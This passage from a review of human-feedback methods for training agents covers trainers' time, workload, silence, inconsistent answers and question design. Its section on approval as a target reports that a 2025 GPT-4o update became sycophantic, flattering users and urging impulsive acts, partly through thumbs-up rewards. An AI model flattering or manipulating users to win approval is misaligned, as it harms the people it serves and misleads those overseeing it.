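| Preferences, Atari game, 5,500 answers | Contractors | Description and 5 min of play | Up to 6 hours |
| PEBBLE, backflip, 50 answers | The researchers | Already knew the method | Up to 3 min |

These figures do not show that COACH takes less time and effort than preference learning. The TurtleBot learned simple reactions from hand-built image features, while the Atari agents learned whole games from the screen. The TurtleBot's trainer was also an expert in the method, and an ordinary owner would first have to learn what kind of feedback the robot needs.

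Published training times often leave out practice as well. Deep TAMER's 15 minutes of training become 25 including the practice session, and the Mountain Car results leave out the first of each trainer's three agents.

Users can spend more time waiting for clips than labelling them. Kazantzidis and colleagues tested an earlier method in which a computer composes new driving clips between rounds of questions, taking 3 minutes and 14 seconds per clip. The version with the best combination of score and safety needed 75 clips, so the person spent about four hours waiting and about 102 minutes labelling. Kazantzidis and colleagues' own method avoids this wait because its clips come from the user's five minutes of driving in the simulator.

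That five minutes also leaves out the time spent collecting data for the simulator, which was built from 600 drives that the researchers recorded by playing the game themselves. If each took about 30 seconds, like the drives in the simulator, the recordings took another five hours. A user can skip this step only if somebody has already collected suitable recordings.

### How long one answer takes

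The figure of four seconds per answer comes from one task, and other tasks take very different amounts of time. Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, timed 21 online workers as they chose AI-generated pictures for a magazine cover. A brief described how realistic and how vivid the picture should be. The workers guided the search with four kinds of feedback: picking the better of two pictures, ranking all the pictures on the screen, ranking only some of them, and moving a slider to change a target or a limit for one of the two qualities. They also rated the mental effort of each kind on a five-point scale.

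| Feedback | Seconds per action | Mental effort (higher is harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 2.8 | 2.75 |
| Slider for a target or limit | 9.7 | 3.75 |
| Full ranking | 11.5 | 2.25 |
| Partial ranking | 16.7 | 3.00 |

The time a kind of feedback took did not predict how demanding the workers found it. A full ranking took four times as long as a choice between two pictures, yet the workers rated it the least demanding of the four kinds of feedback. Ranking only some of the pictures took longer than ranking all of them, probably because the workers first had to decide which ones to rank.

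The number of answers is also a poor measure of the time users spend. After two rounds of feedback, workers with sliders had found better pictures than workers who compared pairs (adjusted p = 0.05), which Chen and colleagues describe as faster convergence. But two slider adjustments take about 19 seconds, long enough to compare nearly seven pairs. Chen and colleagues also ran simulations, without human users, that accounted for the measured time each kind of feedback takes, and the slider method still performed better.

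Behaviour takes longer to judge than a still picture because people have to watch it unfold. The main labeller in the driving study took 7.1 seconds on average to compare two short clips, and a second labeller took 6.4. The main labeller's times varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 6.5 seconds. When the two labellers worked through the same 600 pairs, they both skipped 172 of them, some because the simulated images had broken down. Users still spend time looking at the pairs they skip.

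Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, had people judge longer recordings. Two groups of 20 online workers watched the same videos of a robot reaching, pouring and stirring. One group rated the robot's performance from 0 to 100, as in ordinary evaluative feedback. The other estimated what percentage of the task the robot had completed. Each person gave 30 judgements, which took an average of 23 minutes 10 seconds for ratings and 22 minutes 3 seconds for progress estimates, or about 45 seconds per judgement. Most of that time was presumably spent watching the videos.

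Yu and colleagues also gave both groups the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on perceived workload with scales such as mental demand, physical demand, effort and frustration. They found no significant difference in time or on any of the scales, and concluded that giving progress estimates takes no extra work. But with 20 people per group, they could have missed a modest difference, and their Bayesian analysis of the times favoured no difference by only about 2 to 1.

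Progress estimates might still save users time by reducing the need for repetition. In another online study, two groups of 18 watched recordings of a robot making tea, sometimes with mistakes. When the robot dropped the cup at the start, the standard deviation across people was 28.3 points for ratings but only 15.6 for progress estimates. If people's errors are independent, reaching the same precision by averaging would take (28.3/15.6)² = 3.3 times as many ratings as progress estimates. The advantage was smaller in the other three recordings with mistakes, and in two of those it narrowly missed statistical significance. Yu and colleagues did not train an agent on the estimates, so it is unknown whether their greater consistency leads to faster learning.

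### Judging compared with demonstrating

Knox and colleagues, who developed TAMER, expected people to find judging an agent's behavior easier than demonstrating it. They wrote that giving positive and negative evaluations is "arguably" less of a cognitive load than controlling an agent remotely, but offered no measurements to support this.

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 participants taught a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee by choosing between pairs of simulated movements. The arm had to keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from a laptop and a person. Each participant answered 80 questions, ten for each of two tasks under four conditions.

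In two of the conditions, participants received an explanation of which aspect of the task the robot was unsure about, such as its distance from the person, and were asked to focus on that aspect. The explanations significantly lowered NASA-TLX workload (p = 0.002). Participants also found the questions easier to answer, and the robot learned more accurate rewards. The study separately varied how well the robot chose its questions. Better questions improved what the robot learned but made no difference to workload (p = 0.985).

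Not everybody liked the explanations. One participant preferred to balance the goals themselves, and another was unsure how much weight to give the named aspect relative to the rest. When participants ranked the four conditions, the conditions with explanations had better average ranks, but the differences were not significant.

Merker and colleagues then compared the workload in the two conditions that included explanations to results from an earlier study of theirs. In that study, 12 other people had also read explanations before correcting a robot by moving its arm by hand.

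| NASA-TLX score | Choosing between movements | Moving the arm by hand | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Overall, without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

Choosing took much less physical work. The overall score averages six scales, and physical demand accounts for about two thirds of the gap in overall workload. The other five scales, including those for thought and frustration, together account for only the remaining third, although groups of 12 are too small to rule out moderate differences on them. The groups also came from separate studies, so other differences between the people or the sessions may have affected the scores.

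This is only indirect evidence about the 2009 claim, because it concerns choosing between pairs rather than pressing buttons, and moving an arm by hand rather than by remote control, which is lighter work. It does show that less physical effort need not mean less mental effort.

Beginners can also sometimes manage remote control with little practice. In a university lobby, Yu and colleagues asked 40 passers-by who were unfamiliar with robots to steer a robot arm with a game controller, pick up a jar of topping and pour some onto an ice cream. After up to three minutes of practice, each person had one attempt, and 34 succeeded. Each visit took about 15 minutes, including a replay in which they judged their own demonstration at ten points.

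Fourteen people shook the jar to check the robot's grip, and 17 poured out a little first to check their aim. An agent that copied their demonstrations would copy these unnecessary steps too. Even so, a beginner took only a few minutes to give a complete example of a simple task. Judging an agent's behavior has a clearer advantage over demonstrating in tasks such as helicopter flight, where beginners cannot give a useful demonstration.

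### Users with paralysis

For someone with limited use of their arms, a long series of clicks can be exhausting. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, worked with ten adults with partial or complete paralysis that limited the use of their arms. The participants watched recorded videos of a wheeled robot fetching things in a kitchen. They then expressed their preferences about how fast it should move, how often it should notify them, and how close it should come. Everyone used three methods, in varying order:

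| Method | Average time |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire on each setting | 4 min 10 s |
| Free comments, spoken or typed | 6 min 16 s |
| Comparisons of pairs | Stopped at 30 min, after about 41 of 153 |

The comparisons took about 44 seconds each, more than fifteen times as long as the choices between still pictures. At that rate, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours. Comparisons also had a higher average workload than free comments on every NASA-TLX scale.

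The difference between the questionnaire and free comments was smaller. Comments took two minutes longer but scored lower on mental and physical demand. They scored slightly higher on effort and frustration, which Shankar and colleagues attribute to one exhausted participant who had just finished the comparisons. Without that person the order reverses, so an average over ten people is weak evidence. Shankar and colleagues call the reduction in workload significant but give no p-values for it.

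The pairwise method in this study was also unusually demanding because users had to compare every possible pair, while most preference learning uses only a selection. Merker and colleagues needed only ten questions per task, which at 44 seconds each would take a little over seven minutes, not much longer than the free comments. This comparison is rough because their robot started with some knowledge of the task. Shankar and colleagues argue that even methods that pick the most informative pairs are too demanding for users with severe impairments, but they did not test such a method.

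The two methods that take users less effort shift work to other people. Somebody has to write a questionnaire for each new task and know in advance which settings matter. A language model has to turn free comments into rules for the robot, and those rules then have to be checked. Shankar and colleagues could not say which of the three methods produced the best robot behaviour, partly because nobody finished the comparisons.

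### Ratings and comparisons for the same human time

Comparing methods by number of answers favours those whose answers are slow but informative, so a fair test has to give each method the same amount of time. Kazantzidis and colleagues ran such a test in their driving task. In one version, the person labelled single moments of driving as good, unsafe or neutral, which took 1.7 seconds per label. In another, the person compared pairs of clips, which took 7.1 seconds per pair.

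| Feedback | Answers for the best agent | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for single moments | 2,205 | 61 min |
| Comparisons | 500 | 59 min |
| Comparisons, with ties allowed | 500 | 62 min |
| Comparisons, with ties and safety reasons | 500 | 66 min |

In 20 minutes, a person could have given about 720 labels or 170 comparisons. From that point on, agents trained on comparisons scored considerably better than agents trained on labels for the same human time. A comparison takes four times as long as a label, but it covers two clips of 20 steps each, while a label covers one step. Comparisons alone did not clearly keep the car off the grass more often, but adding safety reasons did, and this took only half a second more per answer.

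Nearly all of this feedback came from one labeller, and a second labeller repeated only some of the comparisons. Each agent's score is an average over ten test drives. This measures how reliably the agent drives, but not how much the result would change with a different labeller.

The labels resemble TAMER's evaluative feedback, but the person gave them at their own pace, one recorded moment at a time. At that pace, the roughly 1,000 judgements in a 15-minute Deep TAMER session would have taken nearly 28 minutes, though a live trainer has to react in time.

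The workload studies also leave out that time pressure. Their participants all judged recordings or simulated movements, so none had to keep up with an agent that was learning as they watched. A live comparison of Deep COACH and Deep TAMER in Minecraft used two of the method's own designers as trainers and did not measure workload. None of these studies had the same people train the same agent once with live ratings and once with comparisons, so how the two compare in effort for an ordinary user remains unknown.

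## Where users' feedback departs from what the methods assume

An owner can spend an hour giving a robot vacuum careful feedback and still train it badly if the feedback doesn't match what the learning method assumes. TAMER works best when the same action always earns the same label, COACH assumes that people judge improvement, and preference learning assumes that their choices follow from a sum of rewards. Most owners have never heard of these assumptions. Researchers have tried to adapt the algorithms to the feedback people give, and more recently to influence how people give it.

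### Too much praise

Nearly everyone who trained the early TAMER agents gave more praise than punishment. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, saw the same tendency in every group of undergraduates in two later Tetris experiments.

One study looked mainly at how much feedback people give. The researchers suspected that people who know they are teaching would give less once the agent played reasonably well, and that the agent would learn less as a result. They therefore told 30 people that they were only critiquing a recording, while another 27 knew that the agent was learning from them. The two groups gave about the same amount of feedback, and their agents played about equally well. On both measures, the data favoured "no difference" by more than 4 to 1, which suggests that designers gain nothing by hiding from trainers that they are teaching.

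In the second experiment, the agent misbehaved by choosing moves it expected its trainer to dislike, and it did so more often the less often the trainer had recently given feedback. Another group trained agents whose misbehaviour followed some other trainer's feedback, and a third trained ordinary TAMER agents. Across all trainers, the groups did not differ significantly in how much feedback they gave, and the ordinary agents learned best. Among the 36 trainers whose agents learned to play well, the misbehaving agent received more feedback than the ordinary one, but only with p < 0.1. Knox and colleagues still count misbehaviour as a way to get more feedback. They suspect the extra feedback was less useful because it helped the agent tell mediocre moves from bad ones, when the agent needed to tell the best moves from good ones. Trainers may also have become frustrated.

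People might praise a robot more if it looks cute. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, showed 14 people recordings of a robot moving a soft toy. A tablet gave the robot either a cute face, with large eyes set low, or a plainer one. For each face, every participant watched two successful attempts and two failures, pressing one key for good and another for bad. The average ratio of positive to negative presses was 2.65 for the cute face and 1.71 for the plain one, but the difference could be due to chance (one-sided p = 0.061). Ratios above 1 could also be accurate, since a failed attempt can include many good movements.

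Eggers and colleagues also modified TAMER to correct for undeserved praise. Their version checks the trainer's feedback against a coded reward, and if the trainer praises too many bad actions, it randomly turns some of the praise into punishment. In a small grid game where two thirds of the feedback was positive, ordinary TAMER never scored above −18. The modified version did better but stayed below 0 for all ten attempts. It also needs a coded reward, and people train agents by hand largely because they don't have one.

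### What silence means

A trainer who eases off leaves the agent to work out what the missing presses mean. The original TAMER ignores silence, while its later version treats silence as a label of 0. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, argue that the right reading depends on the trainer. They asked people to train an animated dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. Rats came from twelve points around the field, and the dog had to run in the right one of four directions. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, sorted 227 training sessions by what the trainer usually did:

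| Trainer's strategy | After a correct action | After a wrong action | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | Praise | Silence | 125 |
| Balanced | Praise | Punishment | 93 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 |

In more than half the sessions, silence was a sign that the dog had made a mistake. Clicker trainers work in much the same way with real dogs.

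Their algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), treats every response, including silence, as evidence about which action the trainer wants. It assumes that the trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. The trainer stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action that seems right to them, and with probability μ₋ after one that seems wrong. The probability of silence is then

$$\text{right action: }(1-\varepsilon)\mu_+ + \varepsilon\mu_-\qquad\qquad \text{wrong action: }\varepsilon\mu_+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu_-$$

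Suppose ε is 0.2, and the vacuum at the rug starts out thinking that the owner is equally likely to want it to cross, stop or go round. It stops, and the owner does nothing. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of evidence, gives a different answer for each kind of owner:

| Owner | μ₊ | μ₋ | Silence if stopping is right | Silence if it is wrong | Probability that stopping is right |
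|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33, unchanged |
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.59 |

With the reward-focused owner, silence is almost as informative as a press of "good". Silence makes stopping 2.8 times less likely relative to each of the other actions, while a press would make it 4 times more likely.

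SABL needs the values of μ₊ and μ₋ in advance. A second version, I-SABL, infers them during training. Once the dog has learned from praise which way to run for some of the rats, I-SABL can estimate both values from how the trainer responded to right and wrong runs for those rats.

In the first user study, SABL assumed a balanced trainer and so learned nothing from silence. It still learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treated feedback as numerical reward. That lead must have come from how SABL handled the feedback trainers did give. In the second study, which recruited from dog-training forums, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. Loftin and colleagues think SABL did worse than in the first study because dog trainers are more likely to be reward-focused. Many participants in both studies never finished training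 a single dog, so the results come from the more persistent participants.

I-SABL assumes that a trainer keeps to one strategy throughout, but *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) notes that people get tired of giving feedback. As long as the vacuum behaves well, a tired owner and a satisfied one look the same, because neither presses anything. Suppose a reward-focused owner has praised the vacuum three times for going round the rug. With the settings above, going round is now 4³ = 64 times more likely to be right than either alternative. If the owner then stops pressing, each silence divides that lead by 2.8, and four silences erase it. The vacuum would unlearn a correct action because its owner was content. MacGlashan and colleagues found a similar problem with TAMER, where fading praise could undo what the agent had learned.

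A tired trainer and a satisfied one can be told apart only when the agent makes a mistake. A satisfied trainer who is still watching will probably react, while one who has stopped paying attention will not. An agent could make deliberate mistakes to find out, like the misbehaving Tetris agent, but the owner would have to put up with them.

### The same question three days later

Silence is less of a problem in preference learning, because the person has to answer each question or say that they can't. But the method assumes that the answers reflect a stable preference, apart from some random error. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this assumption with people who compared two chatbot answers to questions from their own chat history. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices.

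| First judgement | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

Some changes may not have been reversals, since people could also choose "about the same". With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

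Agreement of 68% implies an error rate of roughly 20%, if each person has a fixed preference for every pair and makes errors independently each time. With error probability e, the two answers agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², which is 0.68 when e is 0.2. For the "much better" judgements alone, e is about 0.15. Christiano and colleagues allowed for enough random answers to make 5% wrong when the choice is obvious, so their setting would underestimate how often people like these are wrong. But a page of text can appeal to someone for many reasons, and people may be more consistent about a clip in which a robot falls over.

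*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* made its data more consistent by keeping only the clear preferences. This discarded more than half of the usable answers, leaving 291 of the 673 pairs in which people had preferred one side.

### Good outcomes or good decisions

Perfectly consistent answers can still mislead an algorithm that misreads what they are about. Preference learning usually assumes that people compare the sums of the rewards in two clips. They might instead compare how good the decisions were. The standard measure of this is *regret*, the amount of future reward that the agent gives up by not acting as well as possible:

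$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_{t}\big[\,V^{*}(s_t)-Q^{*}(s_t,a_t)\,\big]$$

Here V* is the value of a state if the agent acts optimally from then on, and Q* is the value of taking a particular action and acting optimally afterwards. Each term is the negative of an advantage measured against optimal behaviour, whereas COACH measures advantage against the agent's current policy.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, use a delivery game to show how the two measures can disagree. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) A vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin, and gains 50 for reaching its goal, which ends the game. Suppose that it starts ten moves from the goal, and that a person compares two clips of three moves each:

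| | Path 1 | Path 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the vehicle does | Drives away from the goal and collects two coins | Drives towards the goal |
| Reward within the clip | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Moves left to the goal | 13 | 7 |
| Best possible total for the whole game | −1 + 37 = 36 | −3 + 43 = 40 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who adds up rewards should pick path 1 with a probability of 0.88. If the formula uses negative regret instead of the sums, the probability falls to 0.02. If the person goes by regret but the algorithm assumes sums, the algorithm will assign a higher reward to the empty squares on path 2 than to the coins.

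An algorithm can be based on regret instead, which earlier work by some of the same researchers found fits people's choices better. But the algorithm then has to estimate what perfect behaviour would achieve under each new version of the reward model, which makes learning harder. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore tried to get people to give answers that fit the algorithm's assumptions.

### Teaching people how to answer

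All participants first learned the rules of the game, including the points. In one experiment, with about 40 people per group, the screen showed each path's summed reward or its regret. This is only a proof of concept, because nobody can calculate those numbers when the reward is unknown. In another, groups of ten learned to work out one of the two measures, practised with feedback, and then compared 50 pairs of paths. A follow-up taught people in the delivery game but tested them in a spaceship game. The last experiment changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

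| Change | Target | Did answers move towards the target? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Summed reward | Yes | No, worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | No | Yes |
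| New question | Summed reward | Slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

The last column compares how often an agent trained on the learned reward behaved almost perfectly, with and without the change. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged this from graphs and did not test it statistically. One result got worse, although they conclude that all the training produced better reward functions. They attribute the decline to a difficulty in recovering a reward function from comparisons of sums. In the new game, training people in regret improved the learned reward without moving their answers closer to regret. Either the training helped in some other way, or groups of ten were too small to give a reliable result.

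The wording of a question can also have side effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, one new question should have made people consider both the reward the vehicle collected and where it ended up, but it moved their answers significantly towards regret instead.

One objection is that this shifts work to the user. Comparisons are appealing because anyone can watch two clips and pick one, and most of that benefit is lost if people must first take a course and then calculate regret. The experiments give the objection some support. In the new game, people trained in regret reported finding it harder to focus and follow the instructions than those trained in summed reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the effort tired them out. They also point out that untrained people's answers were already fairly close to regret, which left less room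 for improvement.

How much the objection matters depends on who gives the answers. A company can train a contractor once and spread the cost over thousands of comparisons. An owner who answers fifty questions about a robot vacuum might spend longer on the training than on the questions. A better question adds almost no work for the owner, but it changed people's answers only slightly. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition, but they have not tried this.

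### What people think the agent can do

Another weakness of regret is that it assumes the agent will behave perfectly after the clip ends. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but if a labeller prefers it and the trained car is a mediocre driver, the car may go over the edge. Dandekar and colleagues propose that people judge actions by their advantage under the policy they believe the agent will follow after training.

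They tested the cost of a wrong belief with simulated labellers in a grid with cliffs. The agent could not avoid making a random move some of the time, and the labeller assumed either the true rate of random moves or a different one. These are the average total rewards:

| Actual rate of random moves | Labeller assumes none | Labeller assumes the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 0.1 | 3.11 | 1.47 |
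| 0.3 | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 0.5 | −8.45 | −7.36 |

A clumsy agent did better when the labeller knew it was clumsy, because answers that assumed perfect control led it too close to the cliffs. At a random-move rate of 0.1, though, the labeller who assumed no random moves produced the better agent, so an accurate belief does not always help. Dandekar and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that if the labeller misjudges an action's value by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in total reward. With γ = 0.99 that limit is 100 times the error, so a small misjudgement could still do a lot of harm.

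They then tested whether real people's beliefs affect their answers. One group watched a video in which a simulated self-driving car obeyed the law and overtook safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of the car. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal.

People who had seen the crash chose caution more strongly than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). Dandekar and colleagues describe the effect as small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis covers 46 people per group out of 259 participants, excluding those who failed attention checks, and includes only answers given with extreme confidence. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that beliefs can influence answers, but not a good guide to how much they usually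 do.

One suggested fix is to tell labellers about the agent's known limits, or to show them recordings of its current behaviour between rounds of questions. Labellers would have more to watch but would not need to calculate anything. The recordings have to be representative, since a developer who left out the crashes could push labellers towards the answers the developer wanted. This fix also conflicts somewhat with training people to follow regret, which teaches them to judge each decision as if the agent will act perfectly afterwards. That is the wrong standard for an agent that will make mistakes.

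### Approval as a target

Users can also give exactly the feedback that a method requires and still train it towards harmful behaviour, if what they approve of is bad for them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

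According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT‑4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company notes that such ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers. It believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had already admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

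The ratings may not have caused the problem on their own, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment of several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks including thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

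Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. The company's user trials normally include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial relied partly on the same kind of approval that had helped train the model. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings are good.

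## Ways to ask users for less

The time a user spends comparing clips is roughly the number of answers multiplied by the seconds each one takes. Researchers have tried to reduce that total in four ways. They ask questions that are easier to answer, get several comparisons out of each judgement, start from a rough reward so that the agent has less to learn, or let a model answer in the user's place. Merker and colleagues also lowered workload by explaining to users what the robot was unsure about. Much of the evidence comes from experiments with simulated labellers, which can show that an agent needs fewer answers, but not that people find those answers easier to give.

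### Questions people can answer

In ordinary preference learning, both clips in a pair come from the same policy, and each new policy is a slightly changed version of the last. The clips therefore often look alike. An owner who sees the vacuum cross the rug twice at slightly different angles can't say which is better, so watching the clips doesn't help train it.

Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, compare clips from different policies instead. Their system repeats four steps:

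1. The agent trains a new policy from scratch, and the system stores the result.
2. The system pairs clips of the new policy with clips of older ones and asks a labeller ten questions. "Can't decide" is a permitted answer.
3. The clear answers train the reward model. A second network, the discriminator, learns from all the answers to predict whether a person could rank a given pair.
4. The next policy trains on a mixture of the two networks' outputs.

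The mixture is

$$r=0.4\,R^{H}+0.6\,R^{D}$$

where $R^H$ comes from the reward model and $R^D$ is the discriminator's average estimate that people could rank the new policy against the earlier ones. Training from scratch frees the robot from its old habits, and $R^D$ pays it for behaving in a way that makes the next questions easy. The discriminator also influences which older policy joins a pair, but hardly at all. At the published setting, the easiest policy to compare has at most a 0.1% better chance than the hardest.

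To find out how different two clips have to be, Kadokawa and colleagues showed five people the same 105 pairs of clips of a simulated four-legged robot. A reference clip above each pair showed the desired posture, and participants picked the clip that came closer to it. The researchers scored each clip by its distance from the target:

$$d=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(\frac{|h-45|}{40}+\frac{|\theta|}{20}\right)$$

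Here h is the height of the robot's body in centimetres and θ is its tilt in degrees. The bigger the gap between the two clips' distances, the easier the pair should be to compare.

When the gap was smallest, participants called about 60% of the pairs indistinguishable. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty, and they made no errors above a gap of 0.3. Above 0.4, everyone could always decide. These gaps are large. If both robots are level, a gap of 0.3 means one is about 17 cm further from the target height than the other, and the robot's body height ranges from 25 to 65 cm.

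The test confirms that people struggle with similar clips, but the five participants did not train a robot. The savings were measured with a simulated labeller that answered "can't decide" whenever the gap fell below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.4, the standard single-policy method failed to reach the target posture within 2,000 questions. DAPPER reached it with less than a third of the questions it needed without the $R^D$ term. Kadokawa and colleagues report an overall saving of about 90% compared with earlier methods, though their system still needs hundreds of answers.

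The drawback is that users have to wait between rounds. Training a new policy took 12 to 13 minutes per round, while giving ten answers at about seven seconds each takes 70 seconds. At that rate, 300 answers would take 35 minutes of judging spread over more than six hours. Even the fastest version of the standard method took about twice as long in total, because it needed many more rounds. The system also learns preferences only about qualities that its designers have listed, such as body height and the timing of the legs, and the tests used at most six of these.

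A developer who has only a fixed set of recordings can't train new policies to get clearer clips. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for the clearer pairs among the existing recordings. A network turns each clip into a point in a 16-dimensional space. Training moves two clips apart if a labeller could rank them and together if the labeller could not. A second rule takes two answered questions at a time and moves the two winners closer together, the two losers closer together, and each winner away from the other question's loser. Because this rule works on pairs of answers, 100 answers give it 4,950 examples. The system then favours new pairs whose distance is typical of pairs that the labeller could rank.

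Mu and colleagues also tried asking only about the pairs that looked clearest. With a simulated labeller, this lowered a robot arm's success rate from 78% to 61% at turning a dial and from 68% to 49% at sweeping an object into a hole. They suspect that the questions had become too similar to each other. For example, it is easy to see that a robot lying on its back walks worse than one on its feet, but the reward model soon learns this, and repeating the comparison adds nothing.

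Asking about the pairs on which several reward models disagree has the opposite weakness. On the dial task, the simulated labeller could rank only 32% of the pairs chosen by disagreement, compared with 76% of CLARIFY's. Mu and colleagues repeated the comparison with human answers on a simulated walking robot, using three runs of 100 answers for each method:

| | CLARIFY | Choosing by disagreement |
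|---|---|---|
| Pairs that labellers could rank | 63% | 53% |
| Choices that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Walking score after training | 421 | 266 |

The labellers were the researchers, and their instructions listed the components of the true reward in order of priority. Ordinary users' answers would probably match that reward less often. Even with the researchers' answers, CLARIFY scored much lower than the 800 or so it reached on the same task with 200 simulated answers, though some of that difference must come from having twice as many answers.

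Recordings also can't show situations that the robot has never met. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, construct the whole question, including the surroundings. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the length of a delivery robot's path and the terrain it crosses, so only the weights w are unknown. The system draws several very different sets of weights from its current beliefs and plans the best path for each, as if that set were what the user wanted. It then picks the two paths that maximise

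$$f=H(w)-\mathbb{E}\big[H(w\mid \text{answer})\big]$$

where H, the entropy, measures how uncertain the system is about the weights. The difference is the amount that it expects to learn from the answer.

Suppose the vacuum assigns equal probability to two possibilities, that its owner cares mainly about the brush or mainly about a clean floor. The table shows how many bits of information each of three possible questions would provide. One bit would be enough to determine which of the two the owner mainly cares about.

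| Chance of picking clip 1 if the owner cares about the brush | Chance if the owner cares about the floor | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.71 bits |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The second question is too hard for either owner, and the vacuum can already predict the answer to the third. The measure therefore favours questions where the system is unsure of the answer but the person is sure.

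In a room without rugs, no choice between two routes would distinguish these owners. CRED therefore also searches over possible surroundings, for example by changing the terrain on a map or moving the objects on a table, and keeps the setting that allows the most informative question. Tung and colleagues report that participants in their user study had a lower mental workload with CRED and preferred it. The method needs a simulator whose surroundings it can change, and it has to plan several paths for every setting it considers. It also can't learn that an owner wants a quiet vacuum unless someone has listed noise as a feature.

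### More comparisons from each judgement

Someone who ranks four clips has compared all six pairs, and a ranking of k clips contains k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. Six comparisons from one ranking give less information than six separate answers, because some follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C. There are 24 ways to order four clips, so a ranking gives at most log₂ 24 = 4.6 bits of information, while a choice between two clips gives at most 1. The online workers who chose magazine covers took about four times as long to rank pictures as to choose between two, so a ranking could save time only if it covered at least four pictures.

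Adding a clip to an existing ranking takes less work. A user can place a new clip in a ranked list of seven with three comparisons, starting with the middle clip, and the reward model gets seven new pairs. But a mistake in the first comparison puts the new clip in the wrong half of the list and can make several pairs wrong.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that lets users compare whole groups of clips. The program sorts the agent's recent behaviour into a tree of similar clips and draws it as a circular chart. Clicking on a branch selects every clip under it. The user puts two groups side by side, removes any clips that don't belong or moves them to the other group, and says which group is closer to the desired behaviour. The program also marks earlier choices on the chart and suggests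 groups on which the reward models disagree.

If the groups have four and six clips, the program could turn the answer into 4 × 6 = 24 pairs, but it records only six, enough for every clip to appear at least once. A user who prefers one group overall may not prefer its worst clip to the other group's best. When Kompatscher and colleagues used all the pairs, the trained agents often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

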